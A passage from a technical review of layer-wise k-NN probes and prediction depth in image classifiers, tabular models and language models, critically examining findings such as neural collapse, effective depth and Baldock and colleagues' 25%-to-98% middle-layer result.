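| Block 9 | 0.847 | 0.923 |
| Block 12 | 0.856 | 0.936 |

The whole model had an accuracy of 0.864. More than half of the rise in both columns comes between the raw input and the end of the first block, and the other 11 blocks add only about three points of accuracy. By the inequality above, the probe at block 1 can be right where the model is wrong on at most 3.8% of query rows, and the probe at block 12 on at most 2.8%. The best layer was one of the last two blocks in 27 datasets and one of the first two in six. Finding a dataset's best layer this way requires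 the true labels of the query rows.

On ImageNet, by contrast, the class neighbourhoods formed almost entirely in the last tenth of the network. The results differ partly because neighbours in the raw tables already predict the right class 77% of the time, whereas neighbours in raw ImageNet photographs rarely share a class. The tables are more like the handwritten digits in this respect. The measures also differ, and a vote among neighbours can give the right class long before most of the neighbours have the right label.

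Easy data cannot be the whole explanation, because another model, TabPFNv2, had a late jump on the same 49 datasets. The accuracy of a linear probe rose from 0.47 at the ninth of its 12 blocks to 0.78 at the tenth. It then fell to 0.60 at the last block, although the whole model reached 0.85. The k-NN probe did worse, agreeing with the model on only 56% of query rows at the tenth block, compared with 81% for k-NN on the raw inputs.

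Biloš and colleagues found that TabPFNv2 uses a different kind of vote from a k-NN probe. Its attention mechanism gives each context row a learned weight, and at the tenth block most of the weight falls on a few rows. Adding up the context rows' labels with these weights gives an accuracy of 0.80. When they made the weights equal, the model's accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about as low as always guessing the most common class. The model compares rows by a learned similarity rather than the straight-line distance that a k-NN probe uses.

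Both curves fall in the third model, Mitra. In version 1.1, k-NN accuracy dropped from 0.764 at layer 7 to 0.688 at layer 12, and agreement from 0.847 to 0.706. The whole model still scored 0.825 on these datasets, six points more than the probe at layer 7. The last five layers make the representation less suitable for k-NN but not for the model's own output stage.

Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, studied six tabular models, including TabPFNv2. Separation between classes generally grew with depth, with some fluctuations. They also trained a separate output stage for each layer and got good predictions from early layers in all six models. The original output stage did much worse on those layers because it works only with the kind of representation the last layer produces.

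This seems to conflict with the late jump in TabPFNv2. The choice of rows for fitting the probe may explain the difference. Rezaei Balef and colleagues fitted their linear probes only on query rows, because the representations of context rows already contain the labels. Biloš and colleagues fitted theirs on context rows and tested them on query rows. Such a probe can learn to read the stored label, which query rows lack, and may then do badly on them until the layers where the model has computed its prediction. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly. The same problem affects k-NN probes, since their bank also consists of context rows, but not the image classifiers, which never receive the label as an input.

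### Neural collapse

In the last layers of a well-trained classifier, the images of each class tend to gather around a single point. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this tendency neural collapse. It appears when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly. Four things happen in the last hidden layer:

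1. The variation within each class becomes negligible, so its training images end up almost at their class mean.
2. The class means move to equal distances from their common centre, with equal and maximally wide angles between them.
3. The weights that the final classifier uses for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean.

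Collapse explains why k-NN probes agree so closely with the network in the last layers. If the stored images of each class lie almost at one point, the 30 nearest neighbours of a new image nearly all come from the class with the nearest mean, which is also the class the network predicts. This near-unanimous vote can still be wrong. If the later layers put a photograph of a bird in flight closest to the aeroplane mean, nearly all 30 votes go to "aeroplane". At a middle layer, where the classes are more spread out, the same photograph might get a divided vote that "bird" narrowly wins.

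*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, 2023) found some collapse in most hidden layers, usually more in deeper ones. Nearly all of the reduction in within-class variation happened in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means grew steadily with depth. The shallower layers were enough for simple datasets, but harder ones needed the whole network.

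### Effective depth

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, turned collapse in hidden layers into a single number for a network. At layer i, they average the representations of the training images in each class c to get a class centre μᵢ(c). They then classify an image x by the nearest centre:

ĥᵢ(x) = the class c for which ‖hᵢ(x) − μᵢ(c)‖ is smallest.

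The effective depth is the lowest layer i at which this rule misclassifies at most a small share ε of the training images. If no layer meets this condition, the effective depth is the total number of layers.

They trained convolutional networks of different depths on CIFAR-10. In every network with at least eight hidden layers, the nearest-centre rule correctly classified nearly 100% of training images from the eighth layer onwards. Adding layers barely changed the effective depth, much as the separation curves of Schilling and colleagues did not stretch out in deeper networks. A network with only three hidden layers also fitted its training images perfectly, but without collapse.

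Effective depth can differ from the layer where the k-NN curve levels off, because class neighbourhoods can form several layers before each class gathers around one centre. In the earlier example, birds cluster at two opposite corners of a square and aeroplanes at the other two. k-NN always classifies them correctly, but both class centres lie in the middle of the square, so the nearest-centre rule can't tell the classes apart.

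TabICLv2 shows this difference in real data. After the first block, the nearest-centre rule had an accuracy of 0.761, about six points below k-NN. After the last block, the two were almost equal, at 0.854 and 0.856. The later blocks improved the neighbourhoods slightly but did much more to gather each class around its centre.

Effective depth is also computed only from the training set, so it gives little information about new images. Galanti and colleagues connect it to test error only by comparing it with the depth a network would need to fit partly random labels.

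If the layers beyond the effective depth mainly tighten existing groups, a network might do without them. Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, tested this by removing late layers partway through training. After each pass through the training data, they calculated

(variance within classes) / (variance between classes)

for every layer on 5% of the training images. As training went on, the ratio tended to rise in early layers and fall in later ones. Once this pattern had stayed the same for 15 passes, they cut off the later layers, attached a small new classifier and continued training.

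The shortened networks had far fewer weights than the full ones and about the same accuracy. This is evidence that the late layers were largely unnecessary, but not that they did harm. If they had been spoiling good representations on a large scale, removing them should have raised accuracy. The test does not rule out harm to a small group of images, because losses on other images could offset the gains on those.

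### Delaying the clusters

Baldock and colleagues changed the training method to see whether they could make the classes cluster later. They suspected a connection with the output margin, which is the difference between the network's highest and second-highest scores before the softmax. Cross-entropy encourages wide margins because the loss keeps falling as the correct class gets more probability. The researchers replaced it with a zero-margin hinge loss. For an image with label y and scores z, this is

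Σ max(0, zⱼ − z_y), summed over every class j other than y.

If a photograph of a horse scores 2.1 for "horse" and 2.0 for "deer", the hinge loss is already zero, so training with it would not change the scores. The cross-entropy loss is still 0.64, so training with that loss would keep pushing the scores apart.

They also trained VGG16 with full-batch descent, which calculates each step from all the training images, and used a very small step size. Standard training estimates each step from a small batch, here 256 images, which adds noise that earlier research had linked to wider margins. Full-batch descent with such small steps takes a lot of computation, so they used only two classes, horses and deer, with 4,096 training images in total.

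| Loss and training method | Accuracy | Mean output margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, small batches | 87.6% | 16 |
| Cross-entropy, full batch | 86.7% | 11 |
| Zero-margin hinge, small batches | 83.9% | 0.06 |
| Zero-margin hinge, full batch | 69.5% | 0.0002 |

Only the two changes together delayed clustering until the last layers. Before those layers, the k-NN probes were only slightly more accurate than in an untrained network.

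The fall in margin from 16 to 0.0002 makes the experiment look like stronger evidence about margins than it is. The hinge loss with small batches had already made the margin more than 200 times smaller without making the classes cluster unusually late, so a margin of that size is not enough by itself to delay clustering. The network with late clusters was also much worse at the task. Its accuracy was only about half as far above the 50% expected from guessing as the standard network's, and its clusters may have formed late partly because it had learned less. Baldock and colleagues acknowledge that many unknown factors may contribute.

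Even so, the four networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs, so the delay must come from the training method. A late rise in a k-NN curve does not by itself show that the images are hard to classify.

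## Prediction depth: the layer at which an input's answer settles

Accuracy and agreement curves average over many inputs. Prediction depth applies the same series of probes to a single input, to find the layer at which its answer settles. Baldock and colleagues number the probe positions from 0 for the raw input to L for the softmax output. If pₗ(x) is the k-NN prediction for input x at position l, and ŷ(x) is the network's final answer, then

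depth(x) = the smallest l for which pₘ(x) = ŷ(x) at every position m from l to L.

Suppose the probes at positions 0 to 5 predict cat, dog, cat, dog, dog and dog for a photograph, and the network's final answer is "dog". The prediction depth is 3. The "dog" at position 1 does not count, because the next probe predicts "cat". The depth is one more than the position of the last probe that disagrees with the network.

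Prediction depth doesn't depend on the true label. If the photograph shows a cat, the depth is still 3, even though the network's answer is wrong. A user can therefore calculate the depth of an unlabelled image, but only after running the whole network. Baldock and colleagues considered comparing the probes with the true label instead, but misclassified images would then need a separate rule. They also considered leaving an image out of training and finding how many layers a network needs to classify it correctly. That would require training many networks, and an image that is relatively easy for a shallow network can be relatively hard for a deep one.

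A single late disagreement can raise the depth a lot. If the vote at position 4 had been 15 for "cat" and 14 for "dog", the depth would be 5 instead of 3. So for images with close votes, the depth may change with k or with the choice of training images in the bank. Adding probes between the existing ones can add a later disagreement but never remove one. To compare networks with different numbers of probes, Baldock and colleagues rescaled the depths to run from 0 to 1.

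The share of inputs that have settled by layer l cannot exceed the agreement at l, because an input with a depth of l or less must agree with the network there. In the tabular model TabICLv2, agreement was 0.897 at block 5, so at most 89.7% of rows had settled by then. The true share is lower if some of those rows later switched to another class and then back.

Prediction depth also requires the last probe to agree with the network. A probe placed after the softmax almost always does, and Baldock and colleagues assign no depth to the rare exceptions. In the tabular model Mitra, however, k-NN at the last layer agreed with the model on only 70.6% of rows. A series of probes ending there would leave about 29% of rows without a depth, even though the model gives an answer for all of them.

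### The networks and their images

Baldock and colleagues trained ResNet18, VGG16 and a fully connected network with seven hidden layers (MLP) on four sets of small images: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers). For each of the 12 combinations of architecture and dataset, they trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of the training images, and kept the other 10% for validation. They also trained 25 networks per combination on the full training set.

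| Accuracy on | MLP | VGG16 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| SVHN | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59% | 83% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29% | 45% | 56% |

With random 90:10 splits, each image is in the validation set of about 25 of the 250 networks and in the training set of the rest. It therefore has two mean depths, one from the networks that trained on it and one from those that didn't. Baldock and colleagues use the difference between them to separate four kinds of difficulty.

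The researchers did not use data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of images, such as mirrored ones. They thought augmentation might affect some images more than others, but did not expect it to change the overall findings. Their networks were not especially accurate. The VGG16 network in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* reached 89.93% on CIFAR-10, compared with 83% in this study. A more accurate network might settle on different answers for many of the images these networks misclassified.

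In ResNet18, the mean prediction depth of training images was lowest for Fashion-MNIST (clothing), followed by SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Baldock and colleagues take this order as evidence that depth reflects difficulty, since it matches most people's intuition about the four tasks. It doesn't quite match accuracy, because ResNet18 was slightly more accurate on SVHN than on Fashion-MNIST. The number of classes probably matters too. A random early vote agrees with the final answer about 10% of the time with ten classes but only 1% with 100, so fewer CIFAR-100 images can settle early by chance.

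Training images whose answers settled at the input looked typical of their class, while those whose answers settled only at the softmax were often confusing or mislabelled. Prediction depths also correlated between networks of the same type with different random starting weights, and between networks of different types. The correlation was stronger between ResNet18 and VGG16, which are both convolutional, than between VGG16 and the MLP.

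### Depth and the consensus class

To find out whether early answers are more dependable, Baldock and colleagues compared the answers of separately trained networks. The consensus class of an image is the class that most of the networks predict when the image is not in their training data. Its consensus-consistency is

C*(x) = (number of these networks that predict the consensus class) / (number of these networks).

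Suppose 25 networks classify a photograph of a bird that none of them trained on, and 20 predict "aeroplane" while 5 predict "bird". The consensus class is "aeroplane" and the consensus-consistency is 0.8. The share of networks that are right, which Baldock and colleagues call the consistency score, is 0.2.

In a plot of consensus-consistency against mean depth, the images lay above a sloping straight line. Nearly all the networks gave the same answer for images with a low mean depth. At greater depths, some images still had a strong consensus, but others had very little. This "linear lower bound", whose slope varied with the dataset, is a pattern in the data rather than a theorem.

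A simple calculation suggests where the straight line could come from. Suppose the probes at positions 0 to 4 predict "bird" for an image in every network. Any network with a different final answer then has a depth of at least 5. If a share s of the networks answer "bird", the mean depth d is at least 5(1 − s), which gives

s ≥ 1 − d/5.

The consensus class is at least as common as "bird", so C* is also at least 1 − d/5. If the mean depth is 1, at least 80% of the networks must agree. Real early probes differ somewhat between networks, but those at the input compare the same pixels against largely the same training images. Part of the bound may therefore follow from the definition of depth and the similarity of early layers.

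The bound holds whether the consensus is right or wrong. If the consensus class is wrong, the true class can get at most the remaining share of the answers, 1 − C*. Nearly every network will therefore misclassify an image with a low depth and a wrong consensus, so retraining is unlikely to help.

In this analysis, the same networks supplied the depth, the consensus class and the consistency. Baldock and colleagues also measured depth separately, using the 25 networks trained on the full training set. They took the depth from one network and the consensus-consistency from the other 24. Test images with a lower depth in the one network still had more consistent answers in the others. Across the validation images, answers with a lower depth were also more often correct. A user with a single network and no labels could therefore treat a high depth as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

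### Learning order and margins

Baldock and colleagues also compared prediction depth with the order in which a network learns its answers. An input's "iteration learned" is the earliest training step from which the network's prediction always matches that of the fully trained network. In VGG16, the correlation between iteration learned and prediction depth on validation images was 0.70 for CIFAR-10, 0.77 for SVHN, 0.79 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.83 for CIFAR-100.

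Some of this correlation may come from how the two measures are defined. Both are based on the last disagreement with the network's final answer, one across layers and the other across training steps. If the network ends on an unusual answer for an image, the last disagreement is likely to come late in both.

Correlations of this size are also common among measures of difficulty. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) calculated a range of difficulty scores, most of them from 40 ResNet-20 networks, for CIFAR-10 training images. The scores included the iteration learned but not prediction depth. All rank correlations between average scores were above 0.6, and one common factor accounted for about 85% of the variation. They conclude that this weakens the case that any one score predicts the others especially well, and cite prediction depth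 as an example. Their correlations are for training images, so they are not directly comparable with the validation results above.

Images with lower depths also tend to have a wider output margin, the gap between the two highest scores, and a wider input margin. The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the image that would change the predicted class. Baldock and colleagues estimated it as

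γ ≈ min over j ≠ i of |zᵢ − zⱼ| / ‖∇ₓ(zᵢ − zⱼ)‖,

where zᵢ is the score of the predicted class and the denominator measures how fast the gap between the two scores changes as the pixels change. If "bird" leads "aeroplane" by 4 and the gap can shrink by 8 per unit of change in the image, the margin for that pair is 0.5.

For CIFAR-10 test images in 25 VGG16 networks, mean prediction depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the output margin and −0.69 with the input margin, both on logarithmic scales. The two results are not independent, because the output margin is the gap between scores, which is also the numerator of the input margin. The output margin is already available with every prediction, so prediction depth is useful as a warning of likely errors only if it adds information to the margin, and these correlations cannot establish whether it does.

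### What an early answer leaves open

An answer can settle early and still be wrong. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* describes a photograph of a truck without a cabin, which the network classified as a ship at a very low prediction depth. The network also settled early on wrong answers for an aeroplane seen directly from the side, where the wings are hard to make out, and a ship with a green deck on green water. In the early layers, most of the aeroplane's neighbours from its own class showed aeroplanes at an angle.

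The tool in that study, DifficultyEyes, compares prediction depth with two other measures. One is the share of an image's nearest neighbours in raw pixels that have a different label. The other is how often people disagree with the image's label, based on 51 human labels per image. Some photographs that people found easy had typical neighbours but settled late. Some of these were of aeroplanes whose vapour trails the network may have mistaken for a bird's neck or leg. The researchers based such explanations on looking at the neighbours, and say they need further testing.

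The network still runs its later layers on an input with an early prediction depth, and they can move an image closer to its class mean without changing the vote. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Does Depth Help?*, using TabPFN-3, a 24-layer tabular model, on 272 datasets. Their "stabilisation depth" is defined like prediction depth, but uses the model's own output stage at each layer instead of a k-NN probe.

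For 72.2% of rows, the prediction reached its final class early and stayed there, although the rows' representations still changed a great deal in later layers. For another 15.8%, the prediction left its final class and later returned to it. These rows have a late prediction depth even if they first reached their final class much earlier, as with the flickering probe in the cat and dog example.

Gong and colleagues also measured how close each row was to other classes by dividing its distance to the nearest row of another class by its distance to the nearest row of its own. The median ratio was 1.52 for rows that settled early and 0.81 for rows that switched repeatedly. Rows with low ratios gained the most accuracy from the later layers. Most answers settled early, but the later layers still improved the predictions. When the researchers fitted a separate output stage to each layer on 72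 of the datasets, accuracy rose from 82.2% at the third layer to 85.6% at the last.

Nobody can know an input's prediction depth at the layer where its answer settles, so depth can't be used to decide when to stop the network early. Three layers in a row may predict "dog" before a later one predicts "cat". Gong and colleagues point out that stopping early requires a signal available while the model is running. Baldock and colleagues warn against assuming that a lower depth is enough for good accuracy, and expect that freezing the later layers would make a network worse on new images.

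### Variation between training runs

Kwok and colleagues found that difficulty scores for individual images vary considerably between training runs. They averaged each score over five networks, ranked the images, and compared the ranking with one from another five networks. An image typically moved 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000 (3–10%), depending on the score. When they divided the images into an easier and a harder half, 5–20% of images changed halves. Scores usually varied more for harder images.

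These figures are a reason for caution about a depth measured on a single network, although they do not include prediction depth itself. Baldock and colleagues averaged over many networks for most of their results. Averages over a whole dataset are easier to reproduce than depths for individual images. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) ranked datasets by mean depth and found the same order in four training runs.

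Some images are consistently harder for one type of network than another. For most difficulty scores, Kwok and colleagues needed only eight carefully chosen images to tell VGG-16 networks from ResNet-20 networks without error. An image's prediction depth therefore depends on both the image and the type of network.

### Finding spurious features

A spurious feature correlates with the correct label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, so a network that relies on it may fail on other data. Murali and colleagues argue that such a feature is harmful only if it is easier to learn than the relevant features, and they use mean prediction depth to measure how easy it is to learn.

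They tested this with pairs of images, one above the other. The lower image was the relevant one, but during training the upper image also indicated the correct class every time. They then blanked out the upper image and measured how well ResNet18 classified the lower one. Each task had two classes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Upper image (mean depth) | Lower image (mean depth) | Accuracy with upper image blank |
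|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 98.95% |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5.0) | 98.30% |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | KMNIST (5.0) | 50.48% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| KMNIST with a white patch (1.1) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 68.78% |

The network learned to use the lower image when the upper one was harder, but mostly ignored the lower image when the upper one was easier. In the last row, where the two depths are close, the result varied between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

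One medical test used DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network, trained to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors treat this condition with a chest drain, which is visible in the image, so a network can recognise treated patients by the drain. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for patients without, where AUC is the chance that a random image with the condition scores higher than a random healthy one. The mean prediction depth was 53.4 on a set of images in which every patient with the condition had a drain, and 75.3 when none did. After the first pass through the training data, the distribution of prediction depths already had peaks at layers 4 and 40, which stayed nearly the same for the rest of training.

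Murali and colleagues had to adapt the measure for networks that were still in training. They used 29 neighbours and left the depth undefined if the vote was within 0.1 of an even split at any of the last three layers. Early in training, many images had no defined depth. As training went on, most of these settled in the later layers. The results changed little with anywhere from 5 to 30 neighbours.

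They also relate prediction depth to usable information, which is how much information about the class a limited set of predictors can extract. Under some assumptions, they prove that convolutional networks can extract more of it from a dataset with a spurious feature than from one without, if the feature lowers prediction depths enough. One assumption is that the information available to k-NN grows by a limited amount at each layer.

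A low depth cannot identify a spurious feature by itself, because the answers for genuinely easy images also settle early. Murali and colleagues treat early peaks as suspicious when the task is hard for people, and use heat maps to see which parts of the image the network relies on. In one example, the training photographs mostly showed cows on grass and birds on water. A ResNet18 trained on them had a peak at the first layer and classified only 59.9% of test images correctly when their backgrounds were swapped. When the training backgrounds were balanced, the answers settled later and accuracy rose to 80.2%.

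Simpler measures may work as well. When Murali and colleagues replaced prediction depth with the uncertainty of a set of linear models, they got the same order of difficulty for their small-image datasets, and the white patch in KMNIST again stood out. Their experiments support looking for unexpectedly easy images, but give weaker evidence that finding them requires hidden-layer probes.

### Human difficulty and language models

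Prediction depth may also help estimate how hard an image is for people to recognise. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) showed people photographs for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and asked them to choose among 50 object names. They measured an image's difficulty as the shortest viewing time at which at least half of the viewers recognised the object. Prediction depth, learning speed and resistance to adversarial changes together explained about half of the variation in this difficulty, but depth alone may explain much less.

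Mayo and colleagues object that such measures depend on the network, its training data and its training method. By these measures, the ObjectNet dataset is much harder than ImageNet, but people found the two about equally hard. *L-WISE* (2024) predicted people's errors on animal photographs using a version of prediction depth with linear probes. Switching to a network trained to resist adversarial changes did not improve the predictions based on depth, but it greatly improved those based on the network's score for the correct class, which can be used only when the true label is known.

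*Anatomy of a failure* (2026) averages prediction depth (with k = 25) and several other scores, including learning speed and how often the network forgets an image during training. Averaging can reduce the influence of one unusual score, but it also hides whether an image is hard because its answer settles late or for another reason.

In language models, researchers usually read a prediction directly from each layer instead of using a k-NN vote. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) trains a small adapter for each layer that turns that layer's representation into a prediction over the model's vocabulary. The prediction depth is the layer from which the top answer stays fixed. This depth correlated with the iteration learned on every task tested, and in 8 of 11 tasks the correlation was stronger than with the same method without trained adapters.

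Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, use a continuous measure that is less sensitive to one late change. At each layer i of a model with L layers, they calculate the surprisal sᵢ of the word that actually comes next, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. The resolution depth is the average position of the changes in surprisal, weighted by their size:

D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|, where vᵢ = (i − ½) / L.

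Suppose the surprisal in a four-layer model goes from 8 to 4 to 2 and then stays at 2. The changes of 4 and 2 are at positions 0.125 and 0.375, so the resolution depth D is about 0.21. If the last layer then raises the surprisal by 0.5, D increases only to 0.26. By contrast, if the last layer changed the top answer, prediction depth would move to that layer. Unlike prediction depth, resolution depth can be computed only if the word that actually follows is known.

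Riccio and Maturo compared resolution depth with reading times for about 82,000 words in eight collections of English texts. People read words with a higher resolution depth more slowly than equally surprising words with a lower one. Adding resolution depth improved predictions of reading time about a third as much as adding the model's uncertainty about the next word. The improvement varied between collections, and the average gain was not statistically significant when the researchers treated the eight as a sample of possible collections.

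## Inputs that a middle layer classifies better than the full network

An image's prediction depth is the layer from which every k-NN probe agrees with the network's final answer, and it depends on whether the network trained on that image. Baldock and colleagues compared the depths of CIFAR-10 training images when the network had trained on them and when it had not, and used the comparison to separate four kinds of difficulty. For one kind, a middle layer of ResNet18 is usually right where the full network is wrong. The accuracies of 98% for the middle layer and 25% for the full network come from images of this kind.

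### Two depths for one image

An image's depth changes when it is held out of training mainly because the network's final prediction for it changes. The network learns to predict the labels of its training images, so a training image's depth shows how early its neighbours agree with its label. For a held-out image, depth shows how early they agree with the network's own prediction, which may be wrong.

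Suppose the k-NN probes at positions 2 to 7 predict "bird" for a photograph of an ostrich in every network. In a network that trained on the photograph, the later probes and the final output also predict "bird", so the depth is 2. A network that did not train on it might switch to "deer" at position 8 and keep that prediction through the final output. Its depth is then 8, because the earlier "bird" predictions disagree with the final output.

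Baldock and colleagues found that an image's two mean depths were usually similar when the consensus class (the most common answer of the held-out networks) was correct, but could be far apart when it was wrong. The pattern was the same for all three architectures and all four datasets.

### Four kinds of difficulty

Each of the two depths can be low or high, which gives four extremes. To illustrate them, the researchers plotted one depth against the other and took the bird photographs closest to each corner, without choosing any by hand.

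| Kind | Depth when held out | Depth when trained on | Typical bird photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | Low | Small garden birds |
| Looks like a different class | Low | High | Birds in flight against a blue sky |
| Ambiguous unless the label is given | High | Low | Ostriches |
| Ambiguous | High | High | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

A low depth in training means that the image resembles other images with the same label. This is true of the ostriches, perhaps because the training set contains other ostriches. Without the label, an ostrich may look as much like another animal as like a bird, so the networks reach their final prediction in a late layer and often predict different classes.

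The kinds describe how a network processes an image, and images can be of the same kind for different reasons. Mislabelled photographs also "look like a different class", because their neighbours favour the class they really show. Baldock and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to clean a dataset fairly. A filter that removes images of this kind would discard correctly labelled birds in flight along with the mislabelled photographs. Similarly, the ambiguous images include damaged photographs, but also members of rare groups that a network needs to see in training to recognise later.

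### The votes from layer to layer

For each kind, the researchers took the 100 images nearest its corner and tracked the votes in networks not trained on them. ResNet18 has 11 probe positions. Position 0 is the raw image, position 1 comes after the first convolution and its normalisation, positions 2 to 9 come after the eight residual blocks, and position 10 comes after the softmax.

For easy images, the true class gets the most votes at every probe position, and its share grows steadily with depth. For example, most of the nearest neighbours of a garden bird image are birds even when the probe compares raw pixels.

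When an image looks like a different class, the votes follow almost the same course, but for the wrong class. For example, a bird against a blue sky has mostly aeroplanes as neighbours from the early layers onwards, and the network's final answer is "aeroplane". A middle layer classifies these images no better than the full network, because it gives the same wrong class.

When an image is ambiguous unless the label is given, such as an ostrich labelled "bird", the true class leads in the early layers with a moderate share of the nearest-neighbour votes. In the later layers, the consensus class, which is usually wrong, overtakes it.

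The remaining ambiguous images start with few votes for either the true class or the consensus class. The consensus class gains a moderate share of the votes in the later layers, and for a sizeable fraction of these images it is the true class. Taking the answer from an early layer would therefore lose correct classifications.

A user who has only an unlabelled image can't easily tell the last two kinds apart, because both have a high depth when held out. They differ in their depth during training, which depends on the label.

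### From 25% to 98%

The votes suggested that a middle layer might do better than the full network on images that are ambiguous unless the label is given. Baldock and colleagues tested this on the 100 CIFAR-10 images nearest that corner. ResNet18 classified 25% of them correctly, while the k-NN probe at layer 4, the end of the third residual block, classified 98% correctly.

Replacing the softmax with a vote does not explain this gap. A k-NN probe after the softmax almost always agrees with the network, so it too must be right on about 25% of the 100 images. Taking the same vote at layer 4 raises accuracy by about 73 percentage points.

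The gap is large, but it concerns very few images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and each of them had a turn in the held-out set. Using layer 4 for the 100 selected images would give about 73 more correct answers, which raises accuracy over the whole set by

73 / 50,000 ≈ 0.15 percentage points.

ResNet18 had an accuracy of 83%, so it would misclassify about 8,500 of 50,000 images. The 73 corrections are less than 1% of these errors. Images slightly further from the corner might add some more corrections, although the advantage of layer 4 probably shrinks with distance. Gaining even the 0.15 points requires knowing which 100 images to change.

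### How the selection shapes the result

The researchers selected images with a low depth in training, and this already makes the vote at layer 4 likely to be right. Consider an image with the label "bird" and the networks that trained on it, and assume that they all answer "bird". If the depth in one of these networks is 4 or less, its probe at layer 4 must predict "bird" too, by the definition of depth. Only a depth of 5 or more leaves room for a different vote. If the mean depth is d, at most a share d/5 of the networks can have a depth of 5 or more, so

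share of these networks in which layer 4 is right ≥ 1 − d/5.

A mean depth of 1 implies that the probe at layer 4 is right in at least 80% of the networks trained on the image. The share can be higher, because the probe at layer 4 may predict "bird" even in a network where a later probe does not.

The 98% comes from networks that did not train on the image, so the inequality does not apply to that figure directly. But the early votes should be similar in networks that did train on it, because one image among 45,000 has little influence on the weights, and if the image stays in its own bank, it supplies only one of the 30 votes.

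The full network is also likely to misclassify images selected for correct early votes and a high held-out depth. Suppose the probes correctly favour "bird" from position 3 onwards, and the depth is 3 in networks that end on "bird" and 9 in those that end on "deer". If 90% of the held-out networks answer "bird", the mean depth is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.6. If only 25% do, it is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 9 = 7.5.

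Together, the two conditions come close to selecting images that layer 4 gets right and the output gets wrong. The choice of layer may also have helped a little. The plot of votes that prompted the test already showed every layer's accuracy on the same 100 images, so the researchers had access to the true labels when they chose layer 4.

Selection does not explain the whole result, because it could not guarantee that 100 such images existed or that their early votes would carry over so well to networks that had never trained on those images. If training on an image had strongly changed its early neighbours, the held-out probe could have scored far below 98%. The experiment is good evidence that later layers sometimes replace a correct, fairly well-supported answer with a wrong one. But it does not estimate how often layer 4 is right when it disagrees with the output, which is what a user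 would need to know.

A user can measure the held-out depth of a new image but not its depth in training. The user could get around this by training ten sets of networks, each with a different label for the image, and seeing which label gives the lowest depth. This would take a lot of computation and would probably just find the label that the early neighbours already favour.

Baldock and colleagues present the result as a sign that their insights can be "directly used to improve prediction accuracy". They are more cautious in their limitations section, where they say they explore no other practical applications and warn that a low prediction depth is not enough for good accuracy. They expect their findings to hold for larger networks, larger datasets and tasks other than image classification, but leave testing this to later work.

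### Using layer 4 for every image

The user can't pick out the right 100 images, and taking layer 4's answer for every image would also change the answers for the other 49,900. A net loss of 73 correct answers among those, or 0.15%, would cancel the whole gain.

The actual loss is probably much larger. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) fitted k-NN probes with k = 10 to each block of a ResNet-18 that classified 92.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Probe accuracy rose steadily with depth and matched the network's only from the fifth block onwards. Layer 4 in Baldock and colleagues' experiment is the end of the third block, where the probes were still less accurate than the network.

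Harley and colleagues also compressed the representations before searching for neighbours, keeping only the leading principal components, the directions in which the representations vary most. Up to the fourth block, k-NN worked best with about 100 components and became significantly less accurate with more. A probe on the full representation, like the one Baldock and colleagues used, may therefore do worse at these blocks than this study's best scores suggest.

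k-NN accuracy also rises with depth in other networks. Cohen and colleagues found a gradual improvement through the layers of a wide residual network on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification*, k-NN on the five successive blocks of ResNet-50 was right on 6%, 10%, 19%, 35% and 64% of images. A middle layer with such a low overall accuracy can still be right on many of the network's errors, but only if something identifies those errors in advance.

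A fixed earlier layer sometimes beats the last one. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) divided a VGG-19 network and a vision transformer into five stages each and fitted new classifiers for CIFAR-10 after removing stages from the top. Accuracy usually peaked with one or two stages removed. The last stage was clearly worse than the best one in the transformer, but only slightly worse in VGG-19. The paper suggests that the top stages may be too specialised for the original training objective. This result supports fitting a new classifier to representations from somewhat below the top, but it only weakly supports taking a vote as early as the third of eight blocks.

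Inputs that are hard to classify don't generally do better with fewer layers. In the tabular model that Gong and colleagues studied, the later layers improved accuracy more, on average, for rows close to other classes than for well-separated rows.

### Evidence from other networks

The 25% to 98% accuracy comparison covers only ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of it. The closest thing to a repeat is in the original study, where the votes for the four kinds of image followed similar patterns in all 12 combinations of architecture and dataset.

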